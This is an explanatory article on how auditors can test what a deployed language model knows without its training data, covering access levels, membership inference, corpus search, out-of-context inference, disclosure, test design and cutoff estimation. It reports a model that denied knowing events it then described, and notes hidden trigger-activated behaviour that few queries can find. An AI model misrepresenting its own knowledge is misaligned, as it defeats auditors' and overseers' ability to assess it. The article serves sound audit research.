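# Auditing what a deployed AI model knows without access to its training data

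## What does an audit of a model's knowledge examine, and what would the training data add?

An audit of a language model's knowledge is a structured test of what information the model can supply, what information it lacks, and which texts went into making it. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, its training corpus, until it predicts well how a passage continues. The corpus also includes the data from later rounds of training, which turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Developers mostly keep the corpus private. Outsiders usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts questions and returns text.

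Suppose a regulator gives an auditor an API key and asks the auditor to find out whether a model knows three things: the steps of a hazardous laboratory procedure, the home address of a private person, and the text of a recent novel. When questioned, the model declines to describe the procedure and gives an address on the right street with the wrong house number. Given the novel's opening line, it continues the text almost word for word for most of a page.

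"No, nearly, yes" looks like the natural summary of these results, but it runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the model can give the information. A correct answer supports this directly if the auditor records the conditions (the wording of the question, the settings and the number of tries) and rules out a lucky guess. For example, a random guess at a house number on a street of forty houses has a one in forty chance of being right. Expressed knowledge is information that a model gives correctly under stated conditions, such as the page of the novel.

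The claim that the model lacks the information is quite different. The refusal is no evidence for it, because developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model may know every step of a procedure that it will not describe. The wrong house number is weak evidence, since another wording might produce the right one. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it knows, and a claim that knowledge is absent is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Some knowledge may also be hidden, meaning that it never appears in the model's answers but a researcher could recover it from the model's internals.

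The claim that a particular text was in the training corpus concerns the model's history. Output that reproduces a page of a novel suggests that the novel was in the corpus, but the model could have learned the page from long quotations in reviews or on fan sites. An API also serves a deployed system, meaning the model together with the instructions, filters, search tools and routing that the provider puts around it, so a search tool may have fetched the page during the audit. Conversely, a model trained on a whole book may be unable to recite a line of it.

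### Four kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can settle depends on access, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide into four kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, and nothing else. The auditor with the API key is in this position.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, most often the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
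- White-box access covers the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and the ability to fine-tune it, which means to train it further on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

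Access to the training data is separate from access to the model, so this list is not a ranking with the data at the top. When Casper and colleagues match techniques to kinds of access, evaluating the data requires outside-the-box access, which white-box access does not supply. Someone who downloads a model with public weights can examine its internals and retrain it but still cannot look up whether the novel was in its corpus.

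An auditor with black-box access also cannot study a filter on the inputs or outputs separately from the model behind it, so a refusal to give the procedure might come from either. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access alone is too little for a rigorous audit, but parts of the industry have resisted that conclusion.

### Probabilities, samples and error rates

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the private address example, with invented figures, the model might follow the words "She lives at number" by assigning a probability of 0.6 to 14, 0.1 to 41, and the remainder to other numbers. The software around the model can then always select the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion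 to the probabilities.

Say that 41 is correct. If the software always takes the top token, the auditor will see 14 however often the question goes in, and the right number will never appear. With sampling, 41 turns up in about one answer in ten. Ten queries will all miss it with a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, and the auditor needs 44 queries for a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with grey-box access reads the 0.1 straight off after a single query. Many APIs do not show token probabilities, and the auditor then has to estimate them by asking again and again. (Whether 0.1 on the right number, against 0.6 on a wrong one, amounts to knowing the address is a separate matter, and the auditor had better decide it before looking at the answers.)

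The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give a passage probability of 0.36. Membership inference, the attempt to judge from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, can use these probabilities. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 50 papers on the subject. Many of them assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on than to other text, and that some threshold separates the two, but the review's own tests gave reason to doubt this.

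Any test of this kind will miss some texts that were in the corpus and flag some that were not, and a report on the test should state how often it does each. Suppose a test is tried on 100 novels known to be in a corpus (members) and 100 known not to be (non-members), and it flags 60 of the members and 5 of the non-members. Its true positive rate is 60 per cent and its false positive rate is 5 per cent. If an auditor applies the test to 1,000 novels of which only 100 are members, then at the same rates it flags 60 members and 45 non-members (5 per cent of 900), so 45 of its 105 flags are wrong.

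Both rates depend on where the tester sets the threshold. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the two rates against each other at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

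The same six scores show how an AUC can make a test look better than it is. One non-member scores 0.7, higher than two of the three members. An auditor who must avoid any false accusation has to set the threshold above 0.7, and so catches only one of the three members. For an audit with legal consequences, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is the figure to look for.

### What an auditor could do with the corpus

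If the developer provides the training corpus, the auditor can answer the question about the novel by searching the documents instead of inferring the answer from the model's behaviour. Fu and colleagues note that comparison with the corpus requires no assumptions about how models behave, unlike methods that work from a model's outputs.

Deciding whether a text was in the training data requires a rule for what counts as the same text. Developers remove duplicates, filter documents and mask parts of them before training, so the version in the corpus may differ slightly from the auditor's copy, and a paraphrase differs more. Fu and colleagues define this rule as a function b(x, x′), which returns 1 if two texts count as the same and 0 if they do not. A text x was in the training data if b(x, x′) = 1 for at least one document x′ in that data. The auditor has to choose b, and a strict b will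 miss a paraphrased chapter that a looser one would catch.

With the training data, the auditor could count how many documents contain the private address. The auditor could also remove any question that appears in the data from a test of the model's general competence. The presence of such questions in the training data, known as contamination, inflates scores.

The corpus would also let the auditor estimate how common a kind of material is by sampling documents at random. A black-box auditor learns only about what someone thought to ask, and Casper and colleagues warn that the design of the inputs biases the results. Random sampling avoids this bias. If 30 documents out of 1,000 contain a home address, the auditor can estimate that between 2 and 4 per cent of the corpus does. The auditor has to search for rare material instead, because a sample can easily miss it. If a sample of 1,000 documents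 contains no hazardous procedure, up to about 0.3 per cent of the corpus could still contain one, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. In a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, that is more than nine million.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their training data, which anyone can search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from one of these models and finds the stretches of text that appear word for word in the training data. For the largest model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training.

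The tool is fast because it uses an old technique, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows that position. It can then find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by opening in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. For 4.6 trillion entries, about 42 halvings are enough. From each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and it drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the runs made of the least common words, up to 5 per cent of the answer's length in tokens, which filters out phrases like "on the other hand". For each remaining run, it shows up to ten source passages, ranked by how well they match the whole conversation. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds.

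In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model's sentence about the building of Seattle's Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair is traced to web pages that contain the same words, which a user can open and judge for reliability. Liu and colleagues caution against treating a match as a cause of the output, or even as support for it. The matches are also not always relevant. In an early round of evaluation, a human judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3.

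Word-for-word search also misses text that someone has lightly altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the variable names had been changed. OLMoTrace did better than the competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. An auditor who searched for the novel or the procedure this way could trust a long match, but if the search found nothing, the corpus might still contain the same content in other words.

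### How often a fact appears, and whether the model knows it

An auditor who cannot ask a model about everything might be able to use counts from its training corpus to predict where it will do well. The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which counted the relevant training documents for each of a set of trivia questions. A document was relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, so for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" it had to mention Dante and Florence. The study covered models with public corpora, including BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the BigScience initiative. BLOOM answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

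Counting at this scale is crude. The researchers read a document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27 per cent contained something useful, and the other 40 per cent only mentioned both names.

Kandpal and colleagues give two reasons to think that the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, and that questions about obscure things aren't simply harder. On a second set of questions, people who could read the necessary background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a public web corpus, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply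 on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had had few, since the original model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, at least for facts of this type.

In the same paper, Kandpal and colleagues also compared the counts across five public corpora that different groups had collected in different ways. The rank correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that two corpora put all the questions in the same order. This smaller result may be the paper's most useful one for an auditor who has no corpus, because a count in a public corpus is a fair substitute if the developer's secret corpus resembles these. Kandpal and colleagues used public counts this way for GPT-3, whose corpus OpenAI had not released, and put the results in an appendix with a warning.

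The stand-in probably works better for Dante than for the private address. The trivia questions mostly concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, while an address may appear only once, on a page that one crawler visited and another missed. Licensed archives, user conversations and machine-written training text are not in public crawls.

Later work found the same pattern in stronger models without counting documents. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) grouped its questions by how popular their subjects are and found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and of Llama 2, a model from Meta, fell from popular subjects to moderately popular ones and fell again for rare ones. Even on the most popular group of general subjects, GPT-4 got only 48 per cent right, and on questions about academic subjects it got 16 per cent right for the best-known names. These models are generations behind those of 2026, so an auditor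 should not apply the percentages to current models. The pattern is still a reason to split results by rarity, because an average over famous subjects is a poor guide to what a model knows about a private person.

### Why the corpus does not settle what a model knows

The number of relevant documents in the training data predicts a model's average accuracy, but it does not settle whether the model knows a particular fact, which is what the auditor wants to find out. BLOOM correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents, so finding ten copies of the private address in a corpus would not have shown whether BLOOM could produce it. Exposure is even weaker evidence of word-for-word recall. Fu and colleagues, summing up several studies, report that a passage generally has to appear repeatedly in training before a model can reproduce it, and that larger models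 and longer prompts make reproduction more likely. Finding the novel in the corpus would therefore not show whether the model can recite it.

A model could also know something that no document in its training data states, and this matters most for the hazardous procedure. Even if a developer deleted every document that describes the procedure, and an auditor confirmed the deletion with a perfect search, the model could in principle still work it out from hints in the remaining documents, each harmless by itself.

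*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models make inferences of this sort. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about "City 50337", an invented name for Paris. The statements gave its distance and direction from known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, but never identified it as Paris. To rule out easy solutions, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had already seen. Each model learned five disguised cities, from about 5,000 statements about each. The researchers then asked kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, without including any of the statements in the prompt. When asked which city a code name stood for, ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent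 for a random guess among the five. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food of the hidden city from a list in which the other options came from neighbouring countries, they put 57 per cent of the probability on the right one.

In other tasks from the same paper, a search of the training data would find even less. In one, the data consisted of single coin flips. No single flip reveals a coin's bias, and it takes well over a hundred flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. Yet the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave for each bias separated the two coins in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. In another task, models that had seen only inputs and outputs of an unnamed arithmetic function could often write its definition.

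When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt, it failed on the cities and the coins. They take this as a sign that the model makes the inference during training, where no transcript records it, rather than while composing its answer.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that performance varied a good deal and depended on the wording of the prompt. The models learned from special datasets built around the hidden fact, whereas a real corpus mixes its hints with irrelevant documents, though its variety might also help. They thought it unlikely that the models of the time could piece together anything as complicated as a dangerous procedure from scattered hints. They made that judgement in June 2024 about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 had already done better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two.

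Experiments since then have found more things that models learn without being told. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which researchers fine-tuned models to always choose the risky one of two options, and the models then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several more. Models trained on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it lived in that century. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models used facts from earlier training documents to interpret later examples.

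All of these results come from fine-tuning on narrow data. They show that the inference can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training on a whole corpus. Because it can occur, an empty search of the training data shows only that no matching document was there. An auditor who wants to know whether the model can describe the procedure still has to test the model.

### How much developers disclose

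Few auditors encounter these difficulties, because few developers let anyone see their training data. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models on a public ranking and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training corpus or made it accessible.

The most systematic count since then is by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, who scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer could publish. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. (The fall is not a clean comparison. The team wrote 55 new items, tightened others, and kept only nine as they were.) Training data was among the weakest areas. Five items concern the properties of the data:

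- its size
- its mix of languages
- its mix of subject areas
- whether any third party has direct access to it
- whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it

The companies earned 15 per cent of these points on average, and eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned none. The average was 31 per cent for how the companies acquired the data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores.

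IBM earned every point for both the acquisition and the properties of its data, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but that companies' scores differ largely because of their own choices. Companies that are open in other ways may still disclose little about the properties of their data. AI21 Labs scored 92 per cent on acquisition and zero on properties. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish their models' weights, but each earned only one point on properties, for stating the size of the data.

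The index covers developers' flagship models as of May 2025. Disclosure by the largest developers has improved little since then. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of the most resource-intensive models. California now requires a public summary of training data, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic posted in response identify no specific datasets. The European Union has had a similar requirement for new models since August 2025. By March 2026, four providers had published a summary, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

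xAI has since added one for its much larger Grok 4.5. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports that it places the model in the top size band for text, images, audio and video and ticks all six categories of source on the official form. He also notes that the size bands often put very different models together. From a form like this an auditor can learn roughly where a developer looked for data, but not whether the novel was in it or how many pages gave the address.

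## What do correct answers show about what a model knows?

Developers disclose so little that an auditor mostly has to work from the model's answers. If a system repeatedly gives correct answers that are hard to guess, this is enough to show that it can supply the information. When the concern is that strangers can get a private person's address from a chatbot, it doesn't matter whether the model memorised the address, inferred it or looked it up with a search tool.

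Repeating a question does little to rule out luck. A model that doesn't know a house number may still give the same guess every time, and that guess may happen to be right. Asking for a second detail helps more. If a guess has a one in 40 chance of matching the house number and a one in 100 chance of matching the last two digits of the phone number, the chance of getting both right is one in 4,000, provided that neither detail helps the model guess the other.

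### Designing the test

To measure how much a model knows about a whole subject, the auditor needs a list of facts. *LivingArena* (2026), a contest in which language models write questions for one another, requires every question to have one definite answer, a correct reference answer and a checking procedure that others can repeat. Public question sets often fail to meet these requirements. For *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), reviewers who did not know how the models had answered checked 690 test items and kept 457. They accepted 83.6 per cent of the items from NQ-Open, a widely used set, but only 42.6 per cent of those from another set, PopQA.

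The auditor then writes several wordings of each question ("Where does she live?", "What is her postal address?") and decides in advance how to combine the results. The model scores higher if a fact counts as known when any wording produces it than if four wordings out of five must produce it. Either rule is defensible, but the report has to state which one the auditor used.

Each wording should go in several times, in a fresh conversation each time so that earlier replies cannot leak into later ones. *KBF* (2026) measured how stable answers are when the questions lie near the edge of a model's knowledge. Across four models, new queries reproduced the recorded answer between 84 and 93 per cent of the time. With a single query per question, then, some of the score would be noise. (*KBF* measured agreement with the earlier answer, whether or not it was right.)

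Auditors also have to decide whether "14 Mill Lane" and "Number 14, Mill Ln" are the same answer. They often give this job to a second language model, and they should check its marks against people's. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did so on 500 questions with two human markers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 with one marker and 0.83 with the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

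### Guessing and sampling error

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can guess the answers. Suppose it gets 70 per cent right on questions with four options. If it knows a share K of the answers and picks at random on the rest, then K + (1 − K)/4 = 0.70, which gives a corrected score of K = (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60, or 60 per cent.

The general formula for correcting a score for guessing is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the raw score and c is the score that guessing alone would earn. The auditor should work out c for the actual questions. On one task in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), c was about 0.27.

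The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no idea. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, it guesses correctly half the time when it doesn't know the answer, so a raw score of 70 per cent means that it knows only 40 per cent of the answers. Open questions largely avoid this problem, which is one reason to use them despite the extra marking.

The last step is to calculate a confidence interval. Suppose the auditor draws 300 facts at random from a long list and the model gets 240 right, or 80 per cent. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/300, or 0.023, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 4.5 points. The sample size is the number of facts, so it stays at 300 even if the auditor asks each question in five wordings, ten times each, and collects 15,000 answers. Putting 15,000 into the formula would make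 the interval far too narrow. Correcting for guessing also widens the interval. A raw score of 70 per cent on 300 four-option questions has a margin of 5.2 points, which becomes 6.9 points around the corrected score of 60 per cent.

### What the list leaves out

The 80 per cent estimate applies only to the list from which the sample was drawn, which survey statisticians call the sampling frame. A pollster with the electoral register can estimate something about all registered voters, but an auditor without the training corpus has no such list of what the model was exposed to. An auditor who samples facts from Wikipedia can estimate the share of Wikipedia's facts that the model can supply, but learns very little about whether it can supply private addresses. *Head-to-Tail* showed that accuracy falls as subjects become rarer, so another list could have produced a very different figure.

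Researchers call the standard design "knowledge probing". *Explaining Black-box Language Models with Knowledge Probing Systems* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as asking a black-box model an outside set of questions, and notes the lack of control for what the model saw in training.

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) replaces preset questions with an open prompt, such as "Tell me everything you know about M.L. King", for each of 10,000 people, places and other entities, and checks every statement in the replies against reference texts. This method finds facts that nobody would have thought to ask about. However, someone still had to choose the entities, and a model may leave out facts that it would have got right if asked directly.

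### Recursive questioning

A more ambitious approach also takes the list of subjects from the model. The GPTKB project starts with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (BMW, foundingLocation, Munich). Each named thing among the objects then becomes the subject of a new query, and the process repeats. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this method to extract 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

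The latest version, GPTKB 2.0, was built by querying GPT-5.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that this took 47.7 million API calls over 70 days, cost $6,992, and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

The main improvement in version 2.0 is that it better distinguishes entities with the same name, such as Munich the city and Munich the 2005 film. When a new name comes up, the software retrieves the five most similar entities collected so far and prompts a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether the name refers to one of them, given the triple in which it appeared. If it matches none, GPT-5.1 writes a short description, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film". The software checks again against entities with the same name, then includes the description when it prompts for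 more facts, so that the model lists facts about the film and not the city. A version that identified entities by name alone listed 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the true number is 21.

Human checkers compared 200 of the triples with web sources and judged 94.5 per cent true and 2 per cent false. A language model with web search judged 92.8 per cent of another 1,000 true, but this figure depends on how much context the model gets. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) withheld the descriptions of the subjects in a companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0*, the share judged true fell to 80 per cent. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) put the earlier version's accuracy at 75 per cent. The two versions differ in both model and method, so the gap does not measure how much OpenAI's models improved.

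An auditor can use such a collection to answer questions about a model that the model itself answers badly. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it answered Chinese, but the triples from GPT-4.1 contained more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones. Recursive questioning also reaches subjects that a ready-made list would miss. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8 per cent were not in Wikidata, the public database that researchers often use to write test questions. Checkers could verify about nine in ten of those missing entities.

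The coverage is still partial, which matters for an audit. Ghosh and colleagues searched version 1.5 for relations that hold personal details and found none for a person's address. GPT-4.1 may still be able to supply one, because the process only follows links outwards from famous subjects and may never have reached a given private person. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, states that the results depend on the prompt and are always lower bounds.

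The results also change from one run to the next. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small versions of the method on single topics with GPT-4.1-mini, ten times each with identical settings. For ancient Babylon, the runs found similar numbers of entities, about 1,670 on average. But of all the entities that two runs found between them, only 33 per cent appeared in both with the same spelling. For companies in the German DAX 40 stock index, the figure was 51 per cent. Counting near-identical names as matches raised the overlap to between 58 and 69 per cent, depending on the topic. Overlap was highest for well-known entities and lowest for those missing from Wikidata, so the method is least reliable for the obscure facts that auditors find hardest to list in advance.

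Some runs never finished. The English ones took about three hours, while the Italian, German and French ones were still going after 96 hours, mostly producing slight variations on earlier names. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the researchers stopped the runs at an average of 440,000 supposed entities about Babylon, and most of what the model had generated was invented. On this evidence, recursive questioning is a good way to find candidates for a list, but the auditor should put those candidates through a designed test before claiming that the model knows them.

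### Estimating what has not come up yet

Recursive questioning doesn't show how much of a model's knowledge it missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey species, and *KnowSum*, a method for language models, uses their solution.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates the method with a classic set of butterfly counts. In two years of trapping, a naturalist named Corbet caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. From another two years of the same effort, he could expect 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

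To see why the signs alternate, suppose a species turns up at random, λ times on average in each period. The probability of missing it in the first period and catching it in the second is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)), and the bracket equals λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …. Multiplied by e^(−λ), the terms λ, λ²/2 and λ³/6 are the probabilities of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times in one period. Adding up over all species therefore gives the expected number caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. The estimate uses Corbet's actual counts in place of the expected ones.

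Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply this to the theorems a model can name. They ask the model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, discard any name they cannot find in reference sources, and merge different names for the same theorem. They count how many theorems came up once, twice and so on, and extrapolate to 100 times as many answers.

For t times the original effort, the simple formula multiplies the first three counts by t, −t² and t³. At t = 100, these weights are 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so a small chance variation in the counts would swamp the result. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version that keeps only the first k counts. It gives the count for s appearances the weight −(−t)^s × P(B ≥ s), where B is the number of successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1). With t = 100 and k = 6, the first three weights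 shrink to about 5.8, −14.3 and 19.0.

GPT-4o named 702 theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, at 1,189 against 1,064. GPT-4o repeated its answers less evenly, and many of them came up rarely, which suggested that it could name more theorems than it had so far. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters named 1,777 diseases, out of an estimated total of 7,564.

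Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions came close, but these tests extrapolated to at most three times the observed data, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. They also observed that the estimates level off at around t = 80, and give this as a reason for stopping at 100. This gives little reassurance, because the formula levels off however much the model knows. With k = 6, the first three weights approach 6, −15 and 20 as t grows.

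The totals also depend on the prompt. Clearer instructions, and asking for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated total of 201 theorems, against 1,331 for a Llama 3 model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude's total was probably lower because it kept repeating the same famous theorems, not because it knew fewer. The method can only estimate how many more names the model would produce if the auditor kept using the same prompt. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that being able to name a theorem doesn't mean being able to state it.

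### How recent the knowledge is

An auditor who cannot list the contents of a model's training data may still be able to estimate when that data ends. Developers often publish this date, called the knowledge cutoff, but some do not. A single date may also be too simple, because different parts of the training data can end at different times.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model fits best. It measures fit by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. For example, a three-token passage with a probability of 0.36 has a perplexity of about 1.4, because the cube root of 0.36 is about 0.71 and 1 divided by 0.71 is about 1.4.

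Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every article and averaged the results after dropping the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. For three models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, the effective cutoff was around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. But the RedPajama model had an effective cutoff in 2019, even though its corpus included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

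Cheng and colleagues could find out why because RedPajama's corpus is public. More than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Web crawls pick up old copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. A model with a recent official cutoff can therefore still give last year's tax rules.

The method needs token probabilities, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use it. Cheng and colleagues moved their results for models with closed training data to an appendix because they could not check those results.

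*LLMLagBench* uses only a model's text answers. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model extract about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then checked them all by hand. They kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers nobody could have known before the event, which ruled out questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the reference answer. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score drops sharply, with a penalty for each additional date so that it does not count every dip.

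| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Drops found in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2023 |

Asking the model for its cutoff works much worse. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

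Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 may reflect a first round of training that ended around then, followed by more selective updates. Yet their results show a drop within the same eight days for Gemma 3 27B, for Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and for two models from Mistral. Four developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting data at almost the same time. The cause may instead be the questions, or the web text that all of these companies use.

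Later work estimates cutoffs for newer models in similar ways. *HindsightBench* (2026) puts the cutoff of GPT-5.5 at June 2025. It gives no date for the small Llama 3.1 8B, because a drop in recall can show only if a model knows a good deal about events, and this model's recall was no better than chance. *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit that estimated a cutoff of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about two months later than the date in DeepSeek's summary of its training data. The same audit estimated December 2024 for a Qwen model whose developer had reported no cutoff.

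All of these estimates of a model's cutoff can come out too early, because developers train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of the questions in *LLMLagBench* about events after December 2024, which looks much the same to an outsider as not knowing the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied any knowledge of events from November 2023 onward. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was in November 2023, it gave information about the meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November, which had been announced only a week before it took place.

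## Does a failure to answer show that the model lacks the knowledge?

The model that denied all knowledge of late 2023 and then described the Biden–Xi meeting had the information when it denied having it. An auditor needs only one successful prompt to show that a model has a piece of information, such as a private person's house number and the last two digits of her phone number. Showing that the model lacks the information would require trying every possible prompt, and an auditor can try only a few. At best, repeated failures set an upper limit on how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test.

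### What zero correct answers can establish

Suppose the auditor draws 300 facts at random from a long list, asks the model about each one once, and gets no correct answers. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0099. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model would answer no more than about 1 per cent of the list correctly. For n questions with no correct answers, this limit is approximately 3/n. The usual formula for a confidence interval does not work here because it gives a margin of zero when the score is zero.

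The 1 per cent is a limit on the success rate with those prompts and one try per question. The share of facts the model could produce with more tries may be far higher. For example, a model might be able to produce half the facts on the list, but each only once in fifty tries. Its success rate would be 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, so it would score zero out of 300 about one time in twenty.

Sampling more answers to each question makes an audit less likely to miss something the model knows. If an answer appears in 2 per cent of samples, a single sample has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. The chance of seeing it at least once rises to 87 per cent with 100 samples (1 − 0.98^100) and 95 per cent with 149. But if the answer appears only once in 10,000 samples, the chance of seeing it in 100 samples is about 1 per cent.

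More tries also bring more lucky guesses. If a street has forty houses, 100 random guesses have a 92 per cent chance of including the right number at least once, and on average 2.5 per cent of them will be right. An auditor who sees the right house number in 2 per cent of the answers therefore has no evidence that the model knows it. The same 2 per cent would be strong evidence if the answer were a full name that the model had no way to guess.

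In theory, a behaviour can stay hidden however many queries an auditor can feasibly make. If only one secret string of 20 random letters triggers the behaviour, there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings to try.

### Wording, refusals and filters

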